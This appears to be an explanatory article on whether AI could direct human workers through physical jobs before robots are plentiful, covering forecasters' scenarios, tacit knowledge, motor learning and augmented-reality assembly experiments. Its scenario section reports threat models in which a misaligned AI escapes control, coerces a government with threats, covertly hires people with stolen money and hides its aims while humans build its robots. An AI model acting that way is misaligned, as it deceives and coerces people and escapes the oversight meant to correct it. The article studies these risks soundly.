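# AI directing human workers while robots are still scarce

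## What the scenario claims and where it came from

AI-directed labor is physical work in which an AI system chooses the actions and people carry them out. A mild form is already common. Warehouse and delivery companies use software instead of a human supervisor to assign, time and check work, which researchers call algorithmic management. Forecasters of advanced AI picture a stronger form, in which a system is better than people at design, planning and diagnosis but has few robots. It gets things built and repaired by talking ordinary workers through each job, movement by movement. If this worked, AI could remake the physical economy without waiting for hundreds of millions of robots. It would also matter for safety, because an AI hostile to people could use the same method to shorten the time it needs them.

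### Why hands would run short

A trained AI system is a file, and whoever has the chips can run another copy of it. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that better AI software can improve every chip already in service, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. Robots are like new chips in this respect, because someone has to build each body before software can move it. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote the note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect millions of copies of a powerful AI to run as soon as its training ends. After the first perfect humanoid robot, they expect factories to take years to produce millions.

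They also think that AI will master physical tasks later than office tasks, because physical tasks vary more and there are few records of how people do them. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Patel in another interview that its robots could fold laundry and would try to clean up a kitchen in an unfamiliar home. He regarded this as a very early stage.

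The result is a dependence period, which begins when AI can do the thinking work of an economy and ends when it no longer needs people for the physical work. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines the end of this period as the point when a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. Until then, AI needs people to maintain the power supply, replace failed equipment and mine the quartz used to make chips. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals at odds with human ones, would therefore destroy itself if it killed everyone before then.

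Intelligence alone does not end an AI's dependence on human workers. Cotra points out that an AI might be able to maintain a power station through robots and still depend on people because nobody had put the robots there. She also expects the period of dependence to have no clear end, with a time when robots do much of the work and nobody can say how replaceable the remaining human workers are.

The obvious way to overcome the shortage of robots is a robot ramp-up, in which production grows from today's level until there are enough robots to replace human physical labor. Forecasters express its speed as a doubling time, the time it takes the stock of robots to double. By Forethought's count, the latest doubling took six years. AI-directed labor is a proposal for the meantime, in which AI directs human workers. They would serve as actuators, meaning they would turn decisions into physical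 motion, and the world already has billions of people with hands to do this.

### Shulman's worker with a headset

Patel had asked Shulman whether existing robots are dexterous enough for the work an AI might want from them. Shulman answered that there are also very few of them, some hundreds of thousands of new industrial robots a year at the time, and that hands are especially expensive, partly because makers lack the control software that would justify producing them in bulk. He said hands are the scarcest of the things a human body provides, since AI would supply the brain and wheels can often replace legs.

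Shulman said that even in an advanced factory, workers spend a limited part of their paid time moving their hands. They spend much of the rest looking at things and deciding what to change. Once AI does the looking and deciding, workers are "more valuable for their hands than their heads". In his scenario, a person with no training in the trade wears a headset with a smartphone. The AI sees and hears the work through the phone and gives spoken guidance, coaching the person better than any human coach. Shulman also mentioned augmented reality (AR), which displays instructions over the worker's view of the real object.

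In his scenario, low-paid workers in poorer countries would gain skills that are scarce where they live, while office workers in rich countries, whose thinking the AI had taken over, would move to physical work. Both groups would build robots, at first in converted car factories. His precedent is the conversion of American industry to military production in the Second World War, which took several years. Once the robots worked day and night and approached the human population in number, human manual labor would lose its value too.

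Patel's guest compared people in this scenario to the chips already in data centers, a large installed stock that better software can put to new use at once. Much of the argument depends on that comparison, which is also its easiest part to attack. Unlike a chip, which runs whatever program someone loads onto it, a worker has to hear the instruction, understand it, have a steady enough hand to follow it, and agree to do so.

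Shulman also assumes a very capable AI. In his account, by the time physical labor becomes the bottleneck, AI has already sped up AI research and is doing the work of hundreds of millions of researchers. This limits what present-day evidence can show. If one of today's assistants fails to guide a beginner through a repair, someone who accepts the scenario can reply that a better assistant would have succeeded. That reply doesn't apply to human limits, such as how fast a person can take in speech or how long fingers need to learn a movement.

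### Later versions

Davidson and Hadshar place AI-directed human labour first in a three-stage "industrial explosion", a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The second stage is fully autonomous factories, and the third is nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of atoms. AI-directed labour comes first because it needs progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise each of them in real time, use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many scattered workers on a complicated project.

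Shulman dwells on the untrained person who suddenly becomes productive, while Davidson and Hadshar focus mostly on bringing average workers up to the level of the best ones. They guess at a roughly tenfold gain, the largest single part of which comes from better-run organizations. Such gains could be real even if spoken AI guidance turned out to teach people poorly. In their account, the stage ends because people can only work so efficiently, and further demand is then met with robots. They call their work a rough research note, and they leave the speed of the first stage open because it depends on regulation and on how readily people adapt. Davidson and MacAskill kept AI-directed human labour as the opening phase in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation of January 2026.

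Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave the most vivid version in a 2025 interview with Patel. He started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines easily do much of what people find clever, such as adding large numbers, but struggle with what people find trivial, such as opening a door. If AI learned to do everything except physical tasks, Bricken said, people might go about in earphones and glasses while an AI watched through cameras, told them what to do and drew a box around the thing to pick up. He called these people "human meat robots" and the prospect really scary.

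In the same conversation, his colleague Sholto Douglas argued from relative value and did not claim that AI systems would want such an arrangement. He said that once AI does the programming, the most valuable thing left for people would be to serve as excellent robots. Douglas attributed the lag in robotics mainly to missing data, since the internet is full of code but has no comparable record of how people move. He expected the phase to last about a decade and thought it would be a terrible one, with jobs gone and material abundance not yet there. Patel disagreed, saying wages might rise because human labor would complement something enormously valuable. Douglas and his colleague also assume much less capable AI than Shulman does. They think current methods, given enough of the right data, could automate office work even if algorithmic progress stalled.

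The scenario has continued to appear in later discussions. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster, describes superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction by phone, as a step towards robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed people with cameras and earpieces as a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, though Lee, a journalist, doubted that anyone would put up with it.

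None of these people reported an experiment. They also know one another's work well. Shulman advised Davidson on an earlier model of AI progress and described Cotra as a colleague, and Patel interviewed Shulman, Bricken and Douglas. The headset looks like one idea shared within a fairly small group, so its repeated appearance is weak evidence that it would work.

### Three settings

Writers on the subject shift between three different situations. Most of what they describe is an ordinary economic boom, in which employers put AI in charge of the work because it is profitable, and workers know that a machine is instructing them and earn a wage for it. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage is an example, as is the exchange between Bricken, Douglas and Patel. This situation requires no deception, and the obstacles are the usual ones of regulation, training and whether people will take the job.

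People might also serve a misaligned AI knowingly. In the second half of his interview with Patel, published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman imagined an AI that had escaped its developers' control and offered advanced technology to a state that lagged behind its rivals, in return for infrastructure and workers to build robots. The AI could back up the offer with threats. Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be so stupid. Shulman answered that each government might fear that another would accept first, and he cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the forces that brought down the Aztec empire were local peoples with grievances of their own. The government would recruit the workers, so the AI's main difficulty would be winning over a handful of leaders. Cotra adds that AI systems might firmly control the world while people still did essential physical jobs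 for them, which makes the dependence period less reassuring.

The remaining possibility is that people serve a misaligned AI without knowing it, on a small or a large scale. On a small scale, an AI could use stolen money to hire people online under false pretenses. Patel objected that banks and paperwork would get in the way. Shulman granted that nobody builds a national army this way, but offered it as a source of limited, quiet actions. On a large scale, a whole society could build chip factories and robots with the help of AI systems that it wrongly believes are under control. Cotra cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), as an example of an AI that secretly gets people to provide its infrastructure.

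In the large-scale version, the AI would need to hide only its aims, not the work, and to a worker on the factory floor the situation would look exactly like the economic boom. Evidence on whether anyone could conceal a large workforce is therefore relevant to covert hiring but has little bearing on this case. A hostile AI would have a reason to let the boom continue because, as Shulman told Patel, killing people early would deprive it of the workers who could build its robots. He made one exception, for an AI that already had a compact set of equipment from which it could rebuild industry without human help, but he called that a very extreme technological demand.

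### Five claims that evidence can test

The scenario is too large to test as a whole, but it contains five claims on which evidence exists or could exist.

1. *Instruction can replace skill.* A novice, meaning a person without training in the task at hand, would have to do a skilled worker's job with the help of task guidance, which is step-by-step help during the work by text, voice, picture or overlay. The main reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, the know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words. Theories of skill help to say which parts of a job words could carry. Controlled experiments can then compare novices who have guidance with novices who lack it, and with trained workers, on speed and errors. The choice of task matters a great deal here, since success at putting together a kit of parts says little about welding.

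2. *Someone can recruit and organize the workers fast.* American war production is the natural historical test, because industry then took in large numbers of people with no factory experience. Warehouses and gig apps show how far software can already go in handing out work. Cases in which AI agents have hired people are newer and much smaller, but they are the only direct examples.

3. *Output rises a lot.* Here the evidence is mostly indirect: differences in pay and productivity between workers and between firms, and models built on them. A well-coached worker still needs tools, materials and a building. Shulman said himself that his estimate was naive in leaving out the delay while industry builds new tools for the workers.

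4. *People comply, or do not notice.* Which of the two is needed depends on the setting. How workers respond to software that gives them orders today is evidence on compliance. For concealment one has to look at past secret projects with large workforces, and at what gives them away.

5. *The robots built in this way then replace the people.* This depends on robot doubling times and on whether robots become good enough to take over the last human jobs. One source of evidence is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, because it produces records of skilled movement, and the lack of such records is what Douglas blamed for the lag.

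A boom requires far fewer than all five claims to be true. If better management alone raised output, the economy could grow considerably even if coached novices stayed mediocre and robots stayed scarce. The last claim is decisive for the dependence period, because an AI with excellent human workers and no robots that can replace them can build a lot but still needs people.

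## What spoken instructions can and cannot teach an unskilled person

How far a voice in an earpiece can replace training depends on how much of a skilled worker's knowledge is tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, started by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses his example that people can recognize a familiar face among a thousand, yet usually cannot say how they do it.

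Polanyi's slogan leaves open whether people fail to put some knowledge into words because they haven't tried hard enough or because no words would do. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of such knowledge in a 2010 book, which Taber reviewed in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013). Relational knowledge could be put into words but has not been, for reasons such as secrecy or the assumption that everyone already has it. Somatic knowledge lies in the body. Taber's example is walking, which he can do although he could not list the muscle contractions involved. Collective knowledge lies in a community and includes knowing how the meaning of a remark or gesture depends on the setting.

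Relational knowledge is no great obstacle to AI-directed labor, since a well-informed AI could state it aloud. Collective knowledge is a smaller problem than it looks, because the worker already has much of it. An adult who has never held a wrench still knows how to cross a busy yard and what a colleague means by "don't touch that". Collins thought that only humans could acquire such knowledge. Taber doubted this, since someone could in principle write down whatever cues people respond to and program them into a machine. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from text, without anyone listing the rules. The main remaining difficulty for an AI that can only talk is teaching physical skill.

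### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

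Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or people had moved between the two, and a first visit was often not enough. Secrecy was part of the problem. Scientists who felt they were competing answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else. Even experts who shared freely left things out, because they did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not make the parts. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminum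 banister rail.

In a footnote, Collins reports hearing of two attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built one. Both failed. This is the study's most awkward detail for AI-directed labor, because an AI that has read everything about a trade but never practiced it is in the same position as that go-between. Two anecdotes cannot prove much, though, and Collins warned that a new experimental field was unusually well suited to illustrating his thesis. Other parts of the study are more encouraging, since the learners were physicists who mostly lacked facts about the device, and telephone calls were among the things that helped them.

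*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a harder case. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after it is set vibrating, and no Western laboratory could match them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. They got a comparable result in June 1999, after he had returned and worked beside them for about 90 hours in one week. The leader of the Glasgow team recalled that "you hardly needed to exchange words".

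Collins listed what such a visit can convey and a paper cannot. People reveal what they had held back, notice that the two sides have been attending to different variables, and can point at a thing or let the other person feel it. The visitor also picks up habits whose importance neither side has recognized, and abilities that people acquire only by long imitation, as they do their native language. An AI watching through a camera could do much of this. It could see that a novice is ignoring something an expert controls, and point by drawing on a display. With enough recordings of good and bad results, it might discover which unnoticed habits matter, but it has no obvious way to convey how tight a bolt should feel.

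### The knowledge gap and the transfer gap

AI-directed labor can therefore fail for two unrelated reasons. The AI may lack the know-how (a knowledge gap), or it may have the know-how but be unable to teach it to a novice through words in the time the job allows (a transfer gap).

Cycling shows the difference between stating how a task is done and teaching a person to do it. Polanyi's rule for staying upright is to steer toward the side on which you are falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of your speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Collins remarked that no human can ride by that formula but that a robot with much faster reactions might, and he concluded that this part of cycling was not so tacit after all. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he had confused the task with a person's knowledge of the task. A robot that rides by the formula does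 not help a person learn to ride.

Polanyi's rule also seems to have been wrong. *Tacit knowledge* (Gourlay, 2005) cites a study of the marks left by wet bicycle tires. A rider who enters a turn quickly first steers briefly away from it, but most riders believe they steer straight into it. An AI that learned a trade by interviewing skilled workers would collect mistakes like this one, so it would do better to watch them work.

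Timothy Lee's objection to the idea of self-sufficient AI is that some of the expertise it would need is hard to write down. In his discussion with Cotra, he imagined that everyone employed in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He said the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from causing one problem. AI systems that inherited the factories could be stuck in the same way. When the interviewer, Clara Collier, raised the American shortage of workers trained in chipmaking, Lee wondered whether the main bottleneck there was moving this unwritten expertise to America.

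Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on the know-how, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. She added that an AI with enough general intelligence could work out what it had not been taught by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. Lee conceded that some AI might by then have the information the others needed, and said that he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. His estimate of "decades" is an untested guess.

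A broader reply does not depend on anyone training an AI for chip factories. Office work also relies on unwritten know-how, such as which customer needs a phone call or when a column of figures looks wrong. An AI that could do nearly every job people do remotely would have had to become good at acquiring such knowledge, and other copies could then use what one copy had learned. This is persuasive for an AI that general, but somebody or something still has to discover a machine's quirks at that machine.

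The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the opposite view, as ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* recounts. He held that nobody can describe the higher levels of bodily skill and program them into a machine, and that machine learning could not reach expert behavior either. Driving is a fair test of his view, and the results contradict it. Even Lee, who is skeptical about robots in general, grants that Waymo's self-driving technology basically works.

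Even if the replies to Lee succeed completely, the transfer gap stays as wide as it was. If the missing item is a machine setting, the AI can read it out and a novice can turn the dial. Lee's example is this easy case. If the missing item is a way of moving, training would give the AI roughly what the technician has, an ability that can't be broken down into sentences. An AI that had learned to control a robot hand this way would know more than it could tell. Learning by trial and error has the same limit, because the AI improves but every new worker still has to learn the movement from the beginning.

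### How hands learn

Psychologists often describe learning a movement in three stages, proposed by Paul Fitts and Michael Posner and summarized in *C-SMB 2.0*, a model of how people learn sequences of key presses. In the cognitive stage, people need conscious attention for every movement and are slow and inaccurate. In the associative stage, they become more accurate and need less conscious control. In the autonomous stage, they move fast and correctly with hardly any effort. Verbal advice helps most in the cognitive stage, while the learner is still working out what to do.

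The model adds an earlier mode, lasting the first 10 to 20 attempts, in which people respond to each signal as it appears. A worker who follows each instruction from an earpiece is in much the same position, and on some jobs could work this way all day. This is slower because the worker has to wait for every signal.

Thinking also contributes more to motor learning than textbooks used to say. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim et al., 2024) reviews experiments in which people reach for a target while the cursor that represents their hand veers off by 45 degrees. People learn to compensate, but when they are told to drop any strategy and reach straight for the target, their hands deviate from it by only about 15 to 25 degrees. The rest of the correction was deliberate aiming, which people can describe and a coach could presumably have suggested. When the cursor's movement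 is mirror-reversed, deliberate strategy accounts for more than 90 percent of the learning.

These are simple laboratory movements, but they suggest where a talking coach would struggle. People can still learn deliberate strategies when feedback is delayed, but to tune a movement unconsciously they need feedback right after it, and a spoken comment inevitably comes later.

Theorists disagree about what the tuning consists of. In the older account, which Gourlay traces through its revisions, a person compares the sensations of a movement with a memory of doing it properly and corrects the difference. That works for slow movements, but fast ones are over before feedback can have any effect, so the person must have organized them in advance. A rival school holds that no stored rule controls the movement and that coordination emerges from the build of the body and its surroundings. If that school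 is right, the expert has no hidden rule for a coach to find.

In *Effect of guided dual-sensory information on motor learning outcomes*, guidance improved basketball beginners' form, but this did not make their shots more accurate. After four weeks of juggling training, older adults in *From stiffness to automaticity* had reached the associative stage and still had to pay attention to what they were doing.

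For the rest, people need repetition. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, state the power law of practice, by which performance improves as a power function of the number of times a person has done the task. In symbols,

$$T_N = T_1 N^{-b},$$

where $T_N$ is the time the $N$th attempt takes, $T_1$ is the time for the first attempt, and $b$ sets how steeply the time falls. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same fraction. If $b$ were 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration, that fraction would be about 24 percent, and a worker on the thousandth repetition would be about six times as fast as one on the tenth.

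Real learning is less regular. Bagayoko (2010) illustrates the law with a chart of a problem-solving task from Newell and Rosenbloom's work, in which the second attempt took 40 percent as long as the first and the twentieth about 10 percent. Successive doublings of practice cut the time by 60, 39, 34 and 31 percent, whereas the law's simplest form predicts the same percentage cut each time. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a delayed exponential curve fit better in a clear majority of the experimental tasks it covered. In a simple assembly task, *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) found slumps and breakthroughs around the trend, and traced one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and the surroundings in which they were working.

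Still, early gains are generally large and later ones small, which partly supports the scenario. Good instructions could shorten the first attempts, when workers spend much of their time working out what to do. Anderson (1982) estimated that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice, and a directed worker might skip many of those hours because the AI already has the skill. But the worker still has to do the repetitions. These curves also track speed, which can improve even if the worker keeps making bad parts.

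### A weld on the first day

Welding combines both kinds of difficulty in one short job. In this example, a worker on their first day has to join two steel plates at a right angle with a wire-fed welding gun, while an AI watches through a camera with a glare filter. The example is not based on an experiment, and its numbers are rough.

Much of a welding job consists of choices. The AI can tell the worker which wire and shielding gas to use, how to set the voltage and wire speed, and how clean the metal has to be. It can give the order of the welds, starting with short tacks that hold the plates in place so that the heat does not pull them out of square. Afterward it can check the seam for pores or a groove melted into the edge, and decide whether the worker should grind the weld out and start again. Since a weld can look sound but be poorly fused inside, the AI may also have the worker cut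 open a test piece. None of this is urgent, so the worker can stop, ask a question and look again. Someone who has never welded could carry out nearly all of it.

After striking the arc, the worker has to keep the tip of the gun a centimeter or two from the metal, at a steady angle, and move it evenly along the joint while watching a small pool of molten steel. Suppose the gun moves at 5 millimeters a second and drifts off the joint. The AI may notice at once, but saying "left a little, and faster" takes about two seconds, and the worker needs perhaps another half second to respond. By then the worker has laid more than a centimeter of bad weld, and the correction may no longer fit what the gun is doing. An experienced welder makes such adjustments all the time without putting them into words. Even a much more intelligent AI could not avoid this delay when giving spoken corrections, because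 people can take in speech only so fast.

A tone that rises as the welding gun strays would reach the worker sooner than even a well-worded spoken correction, although it would not steady a shaking hand. The worker could also practice on scrap, with the AI commenting after each run. This suits deliberate corrections because they can wait. Even with excellent coaching, the worker would need hours or weeks of practice before producing welds that anyone should rely on.

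Or the AI could change the job. It could have someone clamp the plates in a fixture and mount the gun on a motorized carriage, so that the worker only loads the parts, presses a button and unloads them. Collins describes the same step in science, where a difficult experiment becomes routine once someone works out a "turnkey" method that replaces the tacit skill. American war plants did something similar for newcomers by breaking a job into steps that people could learn quickly.

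Spoken guidance should work best for tasks that can be done slowly and where small errors do no harm, such as fitting parts together, plugging in cables or replacing a failed unit. Laboratory work, which researchers have tried with novices using AI help, falls in between because it involves many choices and some steps that require manual skill. Plastering a wall or stitching a wound would be much harder to teach this way.

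## Experiments with augmented-reality work instructions

Fitting parts together and plugging in cables should suit a guided novice better than welding does, and researchers have tested AR instructions for jobs like these for more than twenty years. They compare people who follow AR instructions on a headset or tablet with people who follow instructions on paper or an ordinary screen. In the experiments below, people wrote the instructions in advance. AI systems that watch a task and generate guidance as they go are much newer. Because the instructions already contain the know-how, these experiments bear on the transfer gap more than on the knowledge gap.

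### How an arrow stays on a part

To draw an arrow on a particular bolt, the system has to locate the bolt relative to the wearer's eyes. Tang's 2001 master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Comparative Effectiveness of Augmented Reality in Object Assembly*, describes how much work this took with early equipment. One calibration lined up the virtual workspace with the real one. Another fitted the display to the wearer, who had to align eighteen crosshairs by eye before every use. A magnetic tracker then followed the wearer's head so the computer could redraw the picture as the view changed.

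*Evaluating Augmented Reality Assembly Instructions Delivered via Microsoft HoloLens* (Hoover, Miller and colleagues, 2018) tested assembly instructions on a headset with transparent lenses. The headset found its starting position from printed images and then tracked its own movement. Yellow frames in the air led the worker to the right table, a green box marked the part to pick up, and an animated blue model showed where the part belonged.

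Most systems in these experiments relied on the worker to report finishing a step, by clicking a button or a mouse. Tang's participants said "next", and a person listening changed the picture. Such a system goes on to step 12 even if the worker did step 11 wrong. *Augmented Assembly* (2026) describes newer systems that combine hand tracking with object recognition to check that a stage is complete. Its own system also changes the remaining instructions to suit what the person has built.

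Tools can also do some of the checking. A wrench can measure how tight a bolt is, so the worker does not have to judge it by feel. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) paired such a wrench with an AR display. With the conventional method, 67.6 percent of participants made errors, as they kept switching between the bolts, the instructions and a form to fill in. With AR, nobody picked the wrong bolt or tightened the bolts out of order.

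### Errors and speed

In Tang's experiment, 75 students built a Duplo model in 56 steps. They followed the same pictures in a printed manual, on a laptop, in a headset that did not align them with the bricks, or as an AR overlay that did.

| Instructions | Time (seconds) | Errors | Errors that followed from an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed manual | 864 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Laptop | 686 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
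| Headset, pictures not fixed to the bricks | 668 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| AR overlay | 651 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The printed manual was the only format the overlay clearly beat on speed. The overlay's 35-second lead over the laptop could easily be chance. It reduced errors much more than time, but with fewer than 20 students in each group, the difference in errors between the overlay and the laptop narrowly missed statistical significance. *Experimental evaluation of augmented reality in object assembly task* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2002) puts the reduction at 82 percent. *Comparative effectiveness of augmented reality in object assembly* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2003), which apparently reports the same experiment as the thesis, has more than 500 citations.

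Nearly all of the improvement came from a reduction in errors caused by earlier ones. Tang suggested that people reading a diagram judge a brick's position from the bricks already in place, so after misplacing one they misjudge where the next goes. The overlay showed each brick's correct position regardless of where the earlier bricks had been placed. Isolated slips fell from 2.2 to 1.4 per model, but this change was not statistically significant.

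All the students wore the headset, including those reading from paper. This isolated the effect of the overlay, but it also gave the paper readers a dimmed view only about 28 degrees wide, which workers using a manual don't normally have. Students who used the overlay were much less likely to correct an earlier mistake. Tang attributed this to attention tunneling, in which people watch the highlighted spot and neglect everything else. A worker in that state would struggle to notice a fault that whoever wrote the instructions had not foreseen.

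Boeing paid for a more realistic series of experiments at Iowa State University, in which students built a mock aircraft wing from wooden parts, bolts and wires. According to SME's *XR drives aerospace excellence at Boeing*, AR instructions improved first-time quality by almost 90 percent and cut build time by about 30 percent compared with instructions at a fixed desktop station.

Wearables Insider's *Boeing study validates cost savings of augmented reality* (2015), an earlier account of the series, suggests a different source for that gain. Students with instructions at a fixed station made an average of 8 mistakes on their first attempt and 4 on their second. Those who could carry the same document around on a tablet, with no overlay, made about one mistake each time, nearly 90 percent fewer on the first attempt. If the two accounts measured quality in similar ways, most of the gain in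 accuracy came from having the instructions next to the work.

Hoover and colleagues later added the HoloLens to the comparison. People who used it built the wing faster than those who used AR on a tablet or either kind of ordinary instructions, and few people using either form of AR made errors. But the figures for the other three methods came from earlier studies, so the comparison between the headset and those methods was not randomized.

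*Exploring the benefits of augmented reality documentation for maintenance and repair* (Henderson and Feiner, 2011) describes an experiment in which working mechanics did 18 common tasks inside the cramped turret of an armored personnel carrier. They installed and removed fasteners and indicator lights and connected cables. With AR, they found the right place to work sooner than with a fixed screen or a headset whose text and graphics were not anchored to the parts. The experiment had only six participants, according to a later paper by Gürerk and two co-authors. Its clearest result also concerns finding the fastener, not removing it, which the mechanics already knew how to do.

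*Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0* reports a test in which twenty participants with no mechanical experience replaced seals on water pumps in a controlled environment. AR cut their time by 30 percent and their errors by 51 percent.

Reviews mostly agree on the direction of these effects. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) concludes that AR reduces both time and errors in assembly and maintenance, compared with instructions on paper or a screen. *A Survey on Extended Reality Technologies*, which covers 95 studies, reports reductions of 38 percent in time and 92.4 percent in errors. *The Impact of Augmented Reality Devices on Operator Performance in Manufacturing Contexts* (Belsito, Franciosi and Di Pasquale, 2024) found time savings for only some devices. Large percentages need some caution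 because they depend on how awkward the ordinary instructions were, as the wing experiments showed.

### Novices beside experts

AR would matter most to the scenario if it brought novices up to the standard of trained workers. Greunke, Fan and colleagues tested this at a naval aviation training center in California (*Enhancing Maintenance Workers*, 2021). The 17 novices averaged about five months of military maintenance experience, and the 17 experts nearly seven years. Each person did a 46-step wiring job twice on a replica of a test bench for aircraft electronics, once with a HoloLens and once with written instructions on a desktop computer. About half started with each method.

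Novices were 136 seconds faster on average with the headset, while experts showed no significant difference. Errors occurred in fewer than 1 percent of steps, too few to compare. Novices also found the job much easier with the headset, but experts did not. The average times look less favorable to AR when split by the order in which people used the two methods.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
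|---|---|---|
| Novices, desktop first | 1,063 s (desktop) | 767 s (headset) |
| Novices, headset first | 1,152 s (headset) | 1,048 s (desktop) |
| Experts, desktop first | 1,160 s (desktop) | 944 s (headset) |
| Experts, headset first | 1,071 s (headset) | 917 s (desktop) |

On a first attempt, novices with the headset were no faster than novices with the desktop instructions. The fastest group in the experiment were novices who used the headset after they had done the job once. This fits poorly with the scenario of AI-directed labor, which depends on people doing well at jobs they have never done before.

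Greunke and colleagues concluded that guided novices perform about as well as experts. The figures support this, but the headset seems to have contributed little, because novices with only the desktop instructions also kept up with experts on the first attempt. The researchers had rewritten the Navy's confusing manual so that each step contained a single action, and they suspected that this had made the job easier than the one the experts knew. A well-written list may have been enough for novices to match experts on a task like this. That is encouraging for AI-directed labor, since AI can easily write clear lists, but it also suggests that seven years of experience count for little in this job.

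*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) found a similar difference by experience. In a simulated operation, participants assembled instruments faster with AR than with a paper manual, and the benefit was among those who had used the instrument sets fewer than four times in practice. They also rated the mental demand at 43 out of 100 with AR and 76 with paper.

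### Practice and what people retain

Guidance can make people faster without teaching them to do the job alone. The naval experiment offers weak evidence of this. Novices who had already done the job with the headset took 1,048 seconds when they switched to the desktop instructions, almost as long as the 1,063 seconds taken by novices who had never done it. Experts benefited much more from having done the job with the headset, taking 917 seconds compared with 1,160 for experts who had never done it. With only eight or nine people in a typical group, this pattern could be due to chance. *New workers or new tasks* (2026), which appears to analyze the same experiment, nevertheless recommends written instructions for people who will later have to work without the headset.

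*Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025) followed people for longer and gave them a job that needs some manual skill. At an industrial training center in Zaragoza, automotive apprentices repaired windshields that an expert had damaged with a metal ball. None had learned this repair before. Eleven read the instructions on smart glasses and twelve on a phone, and all repeated the job four weeks later with the same device. The glasses displayed screens of text, with no arrows fixed to the windshield, so the experiment mainly tests the value of having instructions in view with both hands free.

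The first repair took about 49 minutes with the glasses and 48 with the phone. Quality was better with the glasses, at 19.2 points out of 25 against 15.9. Four weeks later the apprentices with glasses were faster, at 35 minutes against 40, but their average quality had fallen to 16.6 while the phone group's had risen to 19.3. This later difference in quality was not statistically significant. Gürerk and colleagues suspected that the group with glasses had sacrificed quality for speed, and within that group the slower workers did tend to get better scores. The expert who scored the repairs had also handed out the glasses, so he knew which device each apprentice had used.

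Everyone kept their device for the second repair, so the experiment cannot show how well the apprentices would have done without it. Evidence on this is scarce in general. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* summarizes meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and puts the overall benefit of AR training at about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained with AR would do better than roughly 73 percent of the comparison group. The benefit was somewhat larger for learning procedures than facts. There is little evidence on how long the knowledge lasts, at least for safety training.

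Trainees who learn an assembly job from instructions projected onto a workbench are slower and less accurate a day later than trainees taught in person. Leaving projected instructions on all the time can make performance worse for both inexperienced and experienced workers, so it helps to reduce them as people learn.

Forgetting matters less in AI-directed labor than in a training school, because workers never have to do the job unaided if the headset is always there. It becomes a problem for the employer when the guidance fails or the job changes, because an employer who has saved on training then has nobody who understands the work.

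### Jobs that leave out the hard parts

A comparison of displays is fairer when no participant has a head start on the task. Tang used Duplo so that specialist knowledge would not affect the result. Hoover and colleagues had people assemble the wing without tools so that experience with tools would not matter. The naval replica had one type of connector, while the real test bench has several. These choices also remove much of what separates a skilled worker from a beginner.

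The parts were also known in advance and fitted together as the instructions assumed. A real mechanic meets seized bolts, parts from the wrong supplier and drawings that no longer match the machine. Instructions written beforehand are of little use then, though an AI that could see the problem might help. The tasks were also short, averaging under 15 minutes for the Duplo model and under 20 for the wiring job, so the experiments did not test fatigue or whether a person can follow prompts attentively for a whole shift.

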